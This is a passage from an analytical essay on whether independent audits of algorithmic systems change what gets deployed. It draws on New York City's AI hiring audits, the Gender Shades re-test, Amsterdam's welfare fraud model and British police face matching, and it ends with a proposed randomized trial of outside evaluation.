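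Nearly all the ratios in those audits were above 0.8. This may mean that the tools were fair, but employers also had a reason to keep bad results to themselves. Breaking the law costs at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. As with drug trials, the published results may be the best ones. Some employers may also have dropped tools that scored badly, in which case the law would have worked without leaving any public evidence.

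A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found less favourable results. It covered 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit usually contains many ratios, so most individual ratios could still be above 0.8. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code.

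The ratios are less reliable because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 20 applicants, all Black and all rejected, did not state their race, the rate for Black applicants would actually be 45 / 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such worst cases and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

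In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. That department had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

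These 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, as explained by Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city was therefore checking companies that had at least tried to comply, and not those that had published nothing. Some of the 17 potential violations concerned whether the auditor was independent. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells such audits.)

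The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Complaints are a poor way to find violations because a rejected applicant who never received a notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved.

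The law has created a market for audits and produced some public data, but nobody seems to have shown that it made an employer change or abandon a tool. Wright and colleagues say the law's design makes it impossible to know whether it has reduced discrimination. In most cases, premise 4 may never have applied, because no auditor examined the tool.

### Naming companies in public

A study with no legal force seems to have had more effect. In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found that it made many more errors on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. They sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese developer of Face++ that December, and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

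Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reran the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the first study? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |

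All three companies in the first study had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft reduced the gap between its highest and lowest group error rates from 20.8 points to 1.5, and IBM reduced its gap from 34.4 to 16.7. In the same August test, Amazon's software misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified about 23%.

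The companies had not seen the test photographs, so they could not have trained on them. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody had tested those two companies' software on these photographs in 2017, and that software may also have improved by 2018. Raji and Buolamwini did not assign companies to the two groups at random, and the named companies may already have been working on upgrades. The timing and the large gains for darker-skinned women still make it likely that the first study had some effect.

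It helped that the researchers could buy access like any other customer, that the right answers were fairly clear, and that the companies were competing with each other. A customer who saw a bad result about Microsoft could switch to IBM. Claimants cannot switch from DWP to a rival, so publicity would have to work through Parliament or the courts, which usually takes longer.

The re-test also measured how the products had changed, but not whether people had changed where they used them. More accurate face analysis may encourage police forces to use it more, which people who object to such surveillance would not consider an improvement.

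### Amsterdam and the British police

Amsterdam spent years building a fair model to detect welfare fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city hired consultants, talked to academics, chose a model that people could interpret, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city adjusted the model and tried it on real applications.

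The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which hosts a page on the same reporting, says that biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. The model also worked no better than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. Political pressure grew, and the city abandoned the project in autumn 2024.

This supports premise 4 but provides less evidence about separating evaluators from developers. The city ran the pilot and decided to stop it. Outsiders advised the city, criticised the pilot and reported on it, but none could veto the model. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports tested the model by sending code to officials, who ran the code on the real data and returned only aggregate results, because privacy law barred the city from sharing individual scores. The city's decision does not seem to have depended on that analysis.

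Amsterdam still stands out for its willingness to test its model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. But Amsterdam lost little by stopping, since its model was no better than its staff. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done with a biased model that caught twice as much fraud.

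In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory, a public research body, tested the software that British police use to compare images of suspects with custody photographs. It found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Police chiefs responded by raising the score required for a match. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change about a month later.

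The laboratory's finding changed how police used the system, but police chiefs restored the old setting once it became clear that the change was losing them leads. They had an argument for doing so, because officers check each suggested match and some of the lost leads would have been real. But the people at risk from a false match had no part in the decision, and the public did not learn of it until December 2025. The chiefs would at least have had to justify the reversal at the time if the laboratory had been able to publish its result immediately or if they had needed its consent.

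### When an audit does harm

An audit can leave people worse off if it makes a system's users trust it too much. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants a year. Managers distrust it, so they recheck the rejections and reverse half of the wrong ones, leaving 100 applicants harmed. A superficial audit then leads the vendor to fix a minor fault, which reduces the wrong rejections to 160. If the managers see the word "passed" and stop rechecking, all 160 applicants are harmed, 60 more than before the audit. The fix would have had to at least halve the wrong rejections to make up for the lost rechecks.

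Some of the New York audits could easily mislead in this way. When an employer lacks enough real data, the city lets auditors use "test data" instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that gave invented applicants scores from a random-number function. Random scores do not differ systematically between groups, so such a test would show little or no bias however the real tool behaved. Another audit based only on test data displayed every result in green, for "clear". One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", including tools for which the race or sex of most applicants was missing. The team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

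The city also lets several employers share an audit based on pooled data about the same tool, so a company may post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. If that company sets a higher cut-off score than the others, its ratios could be quite different from those in the audit. Brundage and colleagues call this type of mistake an "abstraction error", in which someone evaluates a part and treats the result as a verdict on the whole.

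The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) sets out what makes outside assessment effective. It warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people, overlook the most important ways that systems cause harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. It gives New York's law as an example of a scheme whose scope seems too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

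An effective scheme would have to avoid all of these failures, and the hiring law shows how hard that is. Its audits cover race and sex but not age or disability. They compare selection rates, so a tool that chose people at random would do very well. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law applies to them, and those that publish an audit can use it to reassure applicants. Extending the audits to more groups would fix only the gap in coverage.

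Better reporting would reduce the risk of false assurance without giving auditors new powers. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to a public repository and keep old versions online, because some employers replaced the previous year's results at the same web address. Auditors could also avoid the word "passed" and list the groups they left out of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw accreditation from those that do poor work.

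An audit can make people less careful, but having no audit is not necessarily safer. Managers may trust an unaudited tool just as much, especially if the vendor advertises it well. There seems to be little research on how often audits of high-impact AI make people less careful.

### The missing comparison

Few studies compare similar AI systems with and without independent evaluation. Researchers have mostly examined systems that had already been chosen for audit, which may be unusually risky or belong to unusually careful organisations. The Gujarat and NASA experiments made such comparisons, but for pollution audits and ordinary software.

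Governments could run a randomized trial to test whether outside evaluation changes what is deployed. Outside evaluators are scarce, so an agency that wanted them for every high-impact system would have to make some systems wait. It could choose by lot which systems are evaluated first and compare them with those still waiting. All the systems would still go through the ordinary internal review.

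The trial should have three groups, all of which would get the internal review. The second group would also get a separate team from inside the agency, and the third would also get an outside team. Both extra teams would have the same budget, time and access. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from independence or from more checking.

Suppose agencies stop or substantially change 10% of systems after the internal review alone, and 25% when they add an outside team. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about this many systems in each group:

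(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.15² ≈ 97

A trial with three groups would need about 290 systems. US agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, so such a trial is conceivable, but it would have to include most of them or run for several years.

Isolating the effect of independence would be much harder. If the extra inside team led to changes in 20% of systems and the outside team in 25%, the same formula gives about 1,090 systems per group, far more than the agencies have. Having both teams examine the same systems would partly solve this, because researchers could compare the two lists of faults without having to allow for differences between systems.

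Researchers could also measure how well evaluators find faults separately from whether their reports influence decisions. After both teams had written their reports, a lottery would determine which one the official received before deciding. A safety panel would read both and immediately pass on any finding of serious danger, since withholding it for the sake of an experiment would be wrong. Officials in some agencies would also have to publish a reply, to test whether requiring one changes more decisions.

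Counting changed decisions would not show whether the systems had improved. A year later, a third team would therefore measure each system's errors on new cases, without knowing which group the system belonged to. For a fraud model, the team would count the honest people the model flagged and the fraud it missed, and estimate the cost of any delay to its launch. Where an agency had stopped a system, the team would measure how well the old process was working in its place.

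If an outside team found a fault in one agency's hiring tool and the vendor fixed it for every customer, agencies in the other groups would benefit too, and the trial would understate the value of outside evaluation. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by assigning all the users of a product to the same group, though they would then need more systems. If the two teams' lists of faults differed widely but officials made much the same decisions whichever report they received, the obstacle would be the officials' response rather than the evaluators' ability to find faults.
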